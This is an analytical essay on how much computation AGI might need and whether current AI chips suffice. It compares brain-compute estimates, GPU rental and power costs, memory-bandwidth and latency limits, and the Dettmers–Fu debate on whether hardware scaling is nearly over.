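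Carlsmith checked the range by a second method, which starts from a task computers already do. An efficient image classifier running ten times a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He guesses that fully human-level recognition would take about 100 times as many FLOP/s, and that it uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex is 1% to 10% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these percentages "very made-up", so the agreement only weakly supports the range. Estimates from detailed models of the retina are higher, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

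### Where the estimates part

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks a gaming computer with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU could probably run an AGI at human speed. He starts from Carlsmith's formula but takes the low end of each range, with at most 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP per spike. In one model of the cortex that he finds plausible, a neuron's branches do little more than simple AND and OR operations, which might take even less than one FLOP. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, and an RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

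Byrnes also thinks that a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip, without simulating neurons, and might reduce the computation by another factor of 100. He compares this to software that lets a PC play games for the Super Nintendo, a console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Copying the console faithfully took a 3-gigahertz PC, but people in the 1990s played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs with software that copied it less exactly.

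At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They add three orders of magnitude for the complexity of each neuron and two for its decisions about when to fire. Their estimate is higher than Carlsmith's almost entirely because they think more computation goes on inside a neuron. Without these additions, it would be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range.

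Some evidence suggests that neurons are computationally complex. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict the behavior of a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that one such network could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But a smaller network might have predicted the neuron equally well, and much of the detail may not matter for thought. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, gives an intermediate estimate in a reply that Byrnes quotes. He estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, because learning seems to depend on complicated chemistry inside the cell. He says the figure would be much lower for a brain that did not learn.

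Physics gives a reason to doubt the highest estimates. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer with the same power could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, or about 10¹⁹ if it used multiplier circuits like today's. A brain doing the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s would have to operate close to a physical limit or compute in a way that erases far fewer bits. Computing with fewer erasures is possible in principle, so the limit does not rule out the high estimates. However, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far below the limit.

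Byrnes also has a different machine in mind from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. He means an AGI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. He expects that building it will take new ideas. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast the AGIs that developers might have by 2043, which could be far less efficient. Both estimates could be right if the first AGI needs a data center and a later one can run on a computer that fits on a desk.

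### Chips, watts and dollars for one worker

To compare these estimates with real hardware, take Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders credit it with about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s and 700 watts, or 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and the rest of the data center. They assumed a rent of $2.50 an hour. In mid-October 2026, the average in actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Dividing each estimate by 10¹⁵ gives the number of chips, and the rest follows:

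| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100 chips | Power | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 140 watts | $0.27 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | $2.74 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 140 kilowatts | $274 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | $274,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 1.4 gigawatts | $2.74 million |

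The table assumes the chips run at full speed. At the 35% utilization typical of large training runs, each row would need about three times as many chips. The table also leaves out memory, which Carlsmith says is often the tighter limit. Newer chips would probably not have lowered the rent. A Blackwell-generation B200 has roughly two and a half times the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but renting one cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Its spot rent had risen 28% since May, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

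If a human worker costs $25 an hour, the same money rents about nine H100s, or 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The economic dispute therefore depends on whether AGI needs more or less than about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range includes values above and below that figure, so even assuming good software, we can't tell from his evidence whether an AGI on today's chips would be cheaper than a person.

### What 20 watts proves

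People often cite the brain's power consumption as evidence that AI needs a different kind of machine. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, an H100 doing the brain's work would draw 70 times as much power. On the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, H100s would draw seven million times as much.

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible on 20 watts, but a machine could use more power and still be intelligent. The brain had to fit in a skull and run on what a person could gather or hunt, and a data center has neither constraint. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs 14 cents an hour, about a twentieth of its rent. Even a machine that drew a thousand times the brain's power would use only $2 of electricity an hour. The comparison with the brain matters for battery-powered robots and for running a billion copies of a machine.

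AGI might need fewer FLOP/s than the brain. Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's FLOP/s to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many are enough for a new one. The count shows that a bridge of that size can be built with that many bricks, but a better design might use fewer. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could be enough to copy what the brain does, but a more efficient program might need much less.

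### The compute needed to train it

A human childhood gives a low estimate of the computation needed to train AGI. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for twenty years would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice the training compute of GPT-3. Developers have had enough hardware for this for years, so they could train AGI with it if they had a method that learned as efficiently as a child.

The computation needed to train an AGI depends on how efficiently it learns. Byrnes points out that raising a person to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as the adult then uses in a year's work. The analyst Holden Karnofsky has suggested that for AI the ratio could be several hundred million. For a system that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a ratio of 20 means a training run of 6 × 10²² FLOP, while a ratio of 300 million means about 10³⁰. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took around 10²⁷ FLOP, so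 the same AGI could be easy to train on existing machines, or it could be out of their reach and need about a thousand times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra did.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect training to take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP. A million H100s at full speed would need 32 years for the lower figure and about three million years for the higher one. Running one copy would take 100,000 to a million chips, and OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Their estimates therefore support premise 1 much more strongly for training than for running a copy. But the training estimate is the least certain, because it depends on a learning method that nobody has found.

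### The gap of five orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest about "transformative" AGI. They take this to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so a superhuman AGI that cost more than humans would not count.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates that matching the brain takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at 2023 prices. To match a human-level wage of about $25 an hour, the cost must fall by four to five orders of magnitude, through better chips, software that does more with each operation than the brain does, or both. The paper gives this a 16% chance of happening by 2043, assuming developers have found the algorithms for AGI and a fast way to train it.

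They add that if each copy used a gigawatt, 100 million copies would need 100,000 terawatts, roughly 30,000 times the world's average electricity production. With the same figures, the 100,000 or more GPUs that OpenAI used to train Astra could run at most a few human-equivalent workers. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the same GPUs could run about 250,000, and on Byrnes's about 2.5 million.

The first objection is to the figure for the brain, which implies that existing software is already far more efficient than the brain at recognizing images. If the whole brain did 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, the visual cortex would account for at least 10¹⁸, while an image classifier uses 10¹⁰. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and matching human-level recognition would take more computation than the classifier uses. But even with Carlsmith's allowances for both, the classifier's method would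 be at least 10,000 times as efficient as the brain's. Anyone who accepts the high figure should therefore expect engineers to find methods far more efficient than the brain's in other areas too, which would close much of the gap without better chips.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for this possibility. They get their 16% by spreading their forecast over a wide range of requirements, some far below the brain's. Critics can still argue that the range is centered too high. Centering it on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ instead would close the gap at current rental prices.

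Another objection is that five orders of magnitude may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. According to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, the price of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the slower rate, a 100,000-fold reduction would take about seven years, and the forecast covered twenty. The objection assumes that the trend would last that long and would apply to AGI, and both are uncertain. The price decline also includes gains from software and smaller models, so even if the objection is right, it gives no reason to expect most of the reduction to come from better hardware.

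### Altman on "current hardware"

In October 2024, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives answered questions on Reddit. One user asked whether AGI was achievable with known hardware or would take "something entirely different". Altman replied, "We believe it is achievable with current hardware" (AIwire, 2024). His answer comes close to directly denying the claim that Feng and colleagues had made five months earlier.

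Altman gave no argument and no figure that anyone could check, and he was raising money for a company that used those chips. But he knew more than most people about what OpenAI's unreleased models could do, so his answer is some evidence that the company's researchers did not see the type of chip as the obstacle.

Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, called Altman's claim largely meaningless because nobody agrees on what AGI is. That uncertainty has grown since. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls the remark as being about superintelligence, although Altman had been asked about AGI. Lockwood also notes that by August 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

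"Current hardware" is also ambiguous. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* mentions the remark alongside Altman's reported plan to spend $7 trillion on 36 chip plants and more data centers. The remark is consistent with the plan if he meant the current kind of chip in much larger numbers. In that case, he was denying that AGI needs a new chip design, and he could still have accepted premise 1.

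He could have agreed with much of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, because they were asking when AGI would be as cheap as a person, and he was asked whether it was possible. An AGI that ran on 100,000 H100s at $274,000 an hour would prove him right but not meet their definition.

### What an agent costs in late 2026

Brain-based estimates of how much computation AGI would take were more useful when no AI system could do a skilled person's job for long. Leading AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so we can look at how much computation they use on those tasks.

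Chip rental prices give an upper limit on the computation AGI would take. Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's large training clusters, assumes that one copy of a mainstream model from 2024 or 2025 fitted on a server with eight H100s. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's mainstream model, so he infers that one copy of it needed about 120 H100s. The largest models of 2026 may need about as many. If they have 10 trillion parameters, as Nesov estimates, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 125 H100s at one byte each.

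If an agent had all these chips to itself for eight hours, at $2.74 an hour per chip, the rent would be $175 for the eight-chip model and about $2,600 for the 120-chip one. A person at $25 an hour would cost $200, and a good software engineer considerably more. The agent's true cost is much lower than these rents because the same chips serve many users at once.

Counting tokens gives a more realistic figure, though it requires a guess about the length of the task. Nesov estimates that the largest models use about 1.3 trillion of their parameters for each token, which comes to 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP. If the agent processes 10 million tokens, it uses 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 at 35% utilization would take about 21 hours to do this and would cost $57 to rent. With ten times as many tokens, the agent would cost more than the $25-an-hour worker but perhaps not more than the engineer.

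A brain working for eight hours at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, almost the same as the agent. The close match is partly luck, since it depends on the guess of 10 million tokens. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, one of the high estimates, the brain would perform 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. The agent would have to process about a trillion tokens to use as much, which is far more than any reasonable guess.

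Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that they were writing about nearly all valuable work. They set aside "cheap but uneven AGI", and an agent that programs well may be unable to run a kitchen or learn a new job over several months. This is a fair defense of their definition, but it supports their FLOP/s figure less well, because they would still have to explain why a day of the remaining work needs at least about 100,000 times as much computation as a day of skilled programming. A missing learning method seems at least as likely as a lack of computation to explain what agents still cannot do, and more chips would not provide that method.

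### What one working system would settle

A single system that runs on existing chips and meets a given definition of AGI would refute the claim that AGI in that sense is impossible without new hardware. We would not have to know how many FLOP/s the brain performs, or whether the system worked anything like a brain.

The result would hold only for the definition of AGI being used. A system that reached Morris and colleagues' Competent level would settle the question for anyone who accepts that level as AGI. It would not settle it for Feng and colleagues' Superhuman level, which requires efficiency, or for the contest's definition, which requires a human-level price. A definition that includes physical work would also require a capable robot. OpenAI's announcement of an "AGI era" with Astra therefore refutes the claim only for people who think Astra qualifies as AGI. Astra's Blackwell chips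 were newer than the ones Feng and colleagues reviewed, but enough Hopper chips might have done the same work.

Failure to meet a definition of AGI on today's chips would be much less informative, because the cause could be a lack of computation, of suitable data, or of a learning method that nobody had discovered. To support premise 1, a researcher would need to show that a system falls short because it lacks computation, for example by giving the same method more computation and seeing it meet the definition. The extra computation in such a test would most likely come from more chips of the existing kind.

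## Why moving data limits today's AI chips

Adding more of today's chips helps only if data can reach them in time. Over the past few decades, chips have become much more efficient at arithmetic, but their efficiency at moving data has improved far more slowly. For example, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a Google paper (Ma and Patterson, 2026), reports that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

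Reading a number from memory also takes far more energy than doing one arithmetic operation on it. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, found that an H100 uses about 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per 16-bit FLOP when its arithmetic units are busy. They cite 3.44 picojoules for reading one bit from HBM3e, a recent kind of GPU memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 55 FLOP.

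### From the chip to the next building

Rubin is the GPU that Nvidia now sells as the successor to Blackwell. Shipments have passed 1,000 racks a month, or 72,000 GPUs, as 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Each GPU can perform 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The farther away its data are, the more slowly they arrive and the more energy they take:

| Where the data are | Bandwidth per GPU | Energy per bit |
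|---|---|---|
| On the chip | tens of TB/s | well under 1 picojoule |
| In stacked memory beside the chip | 19.2 TB/s | about 3 picojoules |
| On another GPU in the rack | 3 TB/s | about 5 picojoules |
| In another rack | 0.45 TB/s | about 20 picojoules |

The last three bandwidths are from Nvidia's specifications for Rubin. The on-chip figure is typical of recent data-center chips, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The energy figures are approximate, and some describe slightly older hardware.

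On-chip memory, called SRAM, sits next to the arithmetic units but takes up a lot of space per bit. An H100 has only about 120 megabytes of it, so a 70-gigabyte model would need nearly 600 chips to fit in SRAM alone. GPUs therefore keep their models in DRAM, which is much denser. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* estimates that reading a byte from DRAM takes roughly 100 times as much energy as reading it on the chip.

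High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap by stacking up to 16 DRAM chips beside the processor and connecting them through a thousand or more parallel wires. According to Ma and Patterson, one stack of the latest version, HBM4, transfers 1,638 gigabytes per second using 40 watts, or 3 picojoules per bit. Adiletta and colleagues cite an estimate that 74% of this energy goes into moving data along wires inside the stack.

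More of these connections are hard to add because they run along the edge of the processor. Doubling a chip's length and width gives four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory connections. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who doubts that GPUs can improve much further, also starts his argument from the difficulty of moving data. Nvidia has had trouble with memory too. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported in November 2026 that the company cut Rubin's official memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and the speed of its links within a rack from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. The arithmetic speed stayed the same.

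Within a rack, GPUs exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink copper cables. At NVLink speeds, copper works only over short distances, so links between racks use light. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) puts copper at 5 picojoules per bit and conventional optical links at 21. At Rubin's 3 TB/s, each GPU's links would use 120 watts with copper and about 500 with optics, which is why engineers pack so many GPUs into one rack.

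Optical links may soon use less power. Nvidia says that moving the optical parts into the same package as the network switch cuts the power of a 1.6-terabit-per-second port from 25 watts to 5, or from about 16 picojoules per bit to about 3. Nvidia is advertising its own product, but optical links in large AI clusters do use a lot of power. In a presentation for Nvidia, Shainer (2025) put the optical transceivers for 100,000 AI servers at 40 megawatts.

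*The xPU-athalon* (2026) claims a much larger benefit from keeping data on one piece of silicon. It compares the Cerebras CS-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with H100s linked by NVLink, and reports that the CS-3 uses 34,454 times less energy per byte over 161 millimeters. This is hard to believe, because if NVLink takes 5 picojoules per bit, the wafer would take 0.00015, less than a thousandth of what Adiletta and colleagues allow for a single millimeter of wire inside a memory chip.

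Bandwidth per GPU between buildings has no standard value, because it depends on how much fiber the owner installs. The delay is harder to change because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through glass fiber. A signal to a site 1,000 kilometers away therefore takes at least 5 milliseconds.

### Arithmetic intensity

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a calculation depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves. A chip's speed on a given calculation is at most the smaller of two numbers:

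speed = min(maximum FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Rubin can perform 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and read 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory, or about 910 FLOP per byte. If a calculation does fewer FLOP per byte than that, some of the arithmetic units have to wait for data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a figure of about 600 for the H100. Although Rubin's memory is nearly six times as fast as the H100's, a calculation has to reuse each byte about 50% more to keep Rubin busy.

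Multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers, reuses each number many times. To multiply two square matrices with n rows at one byte per number, a chip performs 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 3n² bytes, so the intensity is 2n/3 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs matrices with about 900 rows to stay fully busy, and Rubin needs about 1,370. Training easily reaches this size because it processes thousands of tokens together. Reading a user's prompt does too, because all of its tokens are available at the start.

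When writing the answer, however, a model normally produces one token at a time for each user, because each new token depends on the one before it. With one user, the chip performs only two FLOP for each parameter it fetches, so at one byte per parameter the intensity is 2 FLOP per byte.

### One user, then two hundred

A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each fits easily in the 288 gigabytes of memory on a single Rubin GPU. To produce one token, the GPU has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 3.6 milliseconds at 19,200 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic for that token, 140 billion FLOP, takes only 8 microseconds. When serving one user, the GPU therefore produces at most about 274 tokens per second and leaves 99.8% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

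Reading the parameters also takes much more energy than the arithmetic, about 1.7 joules per token at 3 picojoules per bit, compared with 0.14 joules at the H100's 1 picojoule per FLOP. This supports Feng and colleagues' remark that AI models use more energy to move data than to do arithmetic.

Serving many users together helps because the GPU can read each parameter once and use it for everyone. If parameters were the only data, about 456 users would keep the arithmetic units fully busy. But the GPU also has to store and reread intermediate results for every user's conversation, known as the KV cache. Suppose these take up 1 gigabyte per user:

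| Users served together | Data read per token for each user | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Arithmetic idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 270 | 270 | 99.8% |
| 32 | 102 GB | 188 | 6,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 170 GB | 113 | 11,300 | 91% |
| 218 | 288 GB | 67 | 14,500 | 88% |

The second column shows how much data the GPU reads in one round, which produces one token for each user. The memory is full at 218 users. Each of them waits about four times as long for a token as a lone user would, but the cost per token is 54 times lower. Even with unlimited memory, long conversations would keep the GPU's arithmetic units at most about 15% busy, because each user adds another gigabyte to read.

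Real systems fall short of these ceilings. Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100s, handling 32 requests at a time. While the model wrote answers, the chips reached only 32% of their maximum memory bandwidth and drew 34% of their maximum power. While it read prompts, they drew 90%. Part of the shortfall came from dividing the model among several chips, which made each chip's calculations so small that the time needed to start them became significant.

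These limits make fast answers for a single user expensive, though they don't prevent an AI system from running. That expense matters if an AGI has to react in real time or think through a long problem before a deadline.

### How much memory a group of chips shares

Chips that share a large model have to exchange results several times for every token, so developers prefer to keep the model within a group of chips connected by very fast links. The group's memory limits how large a model developers can serve cheaply.

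Take a model with 10 trillion parameters, Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. At one byte each, the parameters fill 10 terabytes:

| Group of linked chips | Total memory | Groups needed for the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s in a server | 0.64 TB | 16 |
| 8 Rubins in a server | 2 TB | 5 |
| 72 Rubins in a rack | 20.7 TB | about half |
| 9,216 Google TPUs in a pod | 1,770 TB | less than 1% |

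The last row refers to Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. Its pods are far larger than Nvidia's racks, but each chip connects directly to only a few neighbors, so data may have to pass through several chips to reach its destination. Google can also divide a pod into smaller groups. A group of 256 chips has 49 terabytes of memory, still more than twice as much as a Rubin rack.

The group needs enough memory for the parameters and for the conversations of enough users. Nesov estimates that each token uses only about an eighth of the parameters, but different tokens use different ones, so the chips still have to read nearly all 10 terabytes for a large batch. To keep a Rubin rack's arithmetic units busy, about 3,500 users would have to share each reading of the parameters. At 1 gigabyte each, their conversations would take up another 3.5 terabytes. The rack has room for both, while five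 eight-chip Rubin servers would have no space left for even one conversation.

Developers can spread a model over more servers, but data moves between servers at 0.45 TB/s per GPU instead of 3 TB/s. Good engineering can hide much of the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran its V3 model on units of at least 40 eight-chip servers, far more than it needed to hold the parameters. The size of a linked group therefore affects how many chips and how much effort a developer needs to serve a model, but it does not set a firm limit on the model's size.

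Adding chips also speeds up output for a single user only up to a point. In principle, a full rack could read the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example 20,000 times per second. But each layer has to wait for the one before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate a delay of about 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication between chips. With 80 blocks of layers and two multiplications in each, the delays add up to 1.4 milliseconds per token, which limits the user to about 700 tokens per second. Ma and Patterson conclude that for this kind of work, reducing delay in the links between chips matters more than increasing their bandwidth.

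### The delay that caps a training run

Training can use far more chips at once than answering one user can, but it also happens in steps, each of which must finish before the next can begin. Each step processes one batch of tokens and adjusts the parameters. A larger model needs more tokens, and therefore more steps unless the batches grow too.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this to calculate the largest possible training run. Suppose a model has k blocks of layers, each with two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. If each multiplication takes at least a time d, one step takes at least 4kd. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters needs about 20N tokens, or 20N/B steps with B tokens in each batch. The shortest possible training time is then

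T = 4kd × 20N/B = 80kdN/B

Assuming 100 blocks, a delay of 9 microseconds, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the largest model that could finish in time has about 440 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Beyond that size, more chips of the same kind would not help, because the delays alone would fill the three months.

Efficiency drops well before then. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer has to use more chips, so each handles a smaller piece of every matrix. Smaller pieces have a lower arithmetic intensity and require more communication for the same amount of arithmetic. In simulations of H100s in eight-chip servers, utilization for training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP fell below 80% of what a single chip achieves.

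These figures are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A real test would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified model that assumes, among other things, that no chip fails. The final limit also depends on the square of several assumptions, so doubling the batch size or halving the delay would raise it fourfold.

Better hardware could raise the limits somewhat. With NVLink-speed connections between all chips, utilization would drop at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Also cutting every delay tenfold would raise that point to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, but the paper calls this combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

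Larger batches could help more. Each batch gives the training software an estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but beyond a certain size, adding tokens barely improves the estimate. In the simulations, this useful size grows slowly as models improve. If it grew as fast as DeepSeek found in its experiments, utilization would stay high until about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

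The largest training runs of 2026 are still some way below these limits. If GPT-6 Astra took about 10²⁷ FLOP, utilization would drop at 20 times that amount, and the final limit would be at 20,000 times. At an assumed growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, developers would reach the first point in about two years and the second in about seven. The 72-chip racks that came after the H100 should delay the drop in utilization, because they let more of the traffic use fast links.

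Other shortages would probably stop developers before they reached the final limit. A training run at that limit would need about 8,800 trillion tokens, which is more than 20 times the supply of good text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate, even allowing for repetition. Money could also run out, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### Work that tolerates slow links

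Lockwood argues that AI developers now have less reason to build a single giant machine. His main example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was better received than GPT-4.5. He infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older cluster than GPT-4.5, because the two models came out close together and Microsoft had announced only one new machine of the largest size. The evidence is circumstantial, though Lockwood was working at Microsoft then.

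He also looked at data from a couple of dozen recent training runs, which suggested that developers prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days on moderately sized clusters. A short run is easier to staff, and if it fails, the developer loses less time. He attributes the giant sites that Microsoft and Amazon unveiled in 2025 mostly to sunk costs, since the companies had planned them years earlier. If he is right, faster networks and new optical links are also less urgent.

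Astra does not fit this view well. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs only a few months after Lockwood gave his talk, so at least one leading developer still thought a giant run was worthwhile. Delay is also more of a problem in short runs, because the limit on training compute is proportional to the square of the time available. Under the same assumptions, a three-day run could use at most about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still more than any run of 2026 used, so the limit does not affect the moderately sized models Lockwood describes.

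Even pretraining can be divided between distant sites. Lockwood notes that Microsoft plans to do this with its Fairwater data centers. Each site can hold complete copies of the model, train them on different text and exchange parameter adjustments once per step. In a three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP with batches of 4 million tokens, a step lasts about half a second, so a 5-millisecond delay hardly matters. The model would have about 3 trillion parameters, so at two bytes per adjustment, each site would have to send the other about 10 terabytes per second. This is a lot for a long-distance connection, but 100,000 Rubin GPUs have more than 4,000 times as much network bandwidth inside their own data center.

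Reinforcement learning and inference need even less communication between sites. A group of chips that can hold the model can answer users without exchanging anything with other groups. Most reinforcement learning work can also be split this way, because the model writes many separate attempts at each task. A 32,000-token attempt is little more than 100 kilobytes of text. The training software must send out updated parameters, but 70 gigabytes can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about six seconds. As developers shift computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference, limits on a single connected machine matter less. Each group still has to read its own memory, however, so distributing the work does not reduce the idle arithmetic capacity in the earlier example.

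Software can reduce that waste. Storing parameters in four bits instead of eight halves the data to read, which would raise the single user's limit from 274 to nearly 550 tokens per second. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so it reads its parameters less often. Adiletta and colleagues note that speculative decoding works only when few users share a chip. When many users share one, shrinking the stored conversations helps more. If each took up 0.1 gigabytes instead of 1, the same Rubin GPU could serve about 1,300 users at once and keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Its limit would rise from 14,500 to 125,000 tokens per second.

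## Whether AI chips are still improving and how many more can be built

Premise 2 of the hardware argument is that developers cannot get enough computation for AGI by improving today's chips or by building more of them. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) came close to defending this premise. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and developed popular methods for running models at low numerical precision, which is one of the main sources of recent gains in chip speed.

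### Dettmers's case that scaling is nearly over

Dettmers starts from the general rule that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. One reason he gives is that resources take up space, so people can only bring them together at a slowing rate. The other is that most new ideas in a field refine older ones, and each refinement adds less than the last. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions have ruled out theories without explaining dark matter.

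He says this rule did not slow AI for a time because GPUs were improving exponentially, which gave developers exponentially more computation for roughly linear spending. But he thinks GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018", and that manufacturers have since added features that can each help only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small matrices), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that fetches data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. From here on he expects only trade-offs, in which a new number format saves memory but reduces speed, or the reverse. Engineers can still improve how whole racks of chips work together, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

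If better chips no longer offset the rising demand for computation, the cost of each further advance in AI grows exponentially. Dettmers therefore estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

He concludes that AGI will not happen, not that it needs a new platform. He expects small further gains from memory and chip packaging, and he considers the transformer close to the physical optimum. So he defends something like premise 2 but proposes no machine that would satisfy premise 3. His conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work, because he thinks the data for training robots are too expensive to collect. He still considers AI useful, and in January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

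### Fu's reply about idle capacity

Dan Fu leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. He published a reply within a week or so. According to his employer's summary, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that hardware has limits but thinks AI systems are far from reaching them. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the chips' maximum FLOP/s, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software and training in 4-bit arithmetic could use much of the remaining capacity. Fu also argues that released models lag behind what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips.

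Events have supported his point about the lag. OpenAI released Astra, which it trained on Blackwell GPUs, nine months after he wrote.

It is harder to judge how much of the chips' capacity sits idle, because estimates differ. Baobao Algorithm Notes calculates a utilization of about 37% for the same DeepSeek run in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*. The figures probably differ because DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which its chips perform twice as fast as 16-bit. A run at 37% of the 16-bit maximum is therefore at only about 18% of the 8-bit maximum.

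Utilization has also risen slowly, by about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2) among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates. A forum reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* similarly puts the gain from system software at about twofold, disputing another writer's estimate of up to 20-fold.

Even if developers tripled utilization from 20% to 60%, they could do so only once. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a tripling would equal about eight months of growth. Fu's spare capacity is therefore a one-off gain, like the features on Dettmers's list.

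Much of the idle capacity in inference is also unusable because the arithmetic units are waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their maximum speed when arithmetic was the limit, but only 30% of their maximum bandwidth when memory was. The 30% figure also includes time spent on communication between GPUs. The possible improvement is therefore closer to threefold than to the tenfold or more that single-digit utilization seems to imply.

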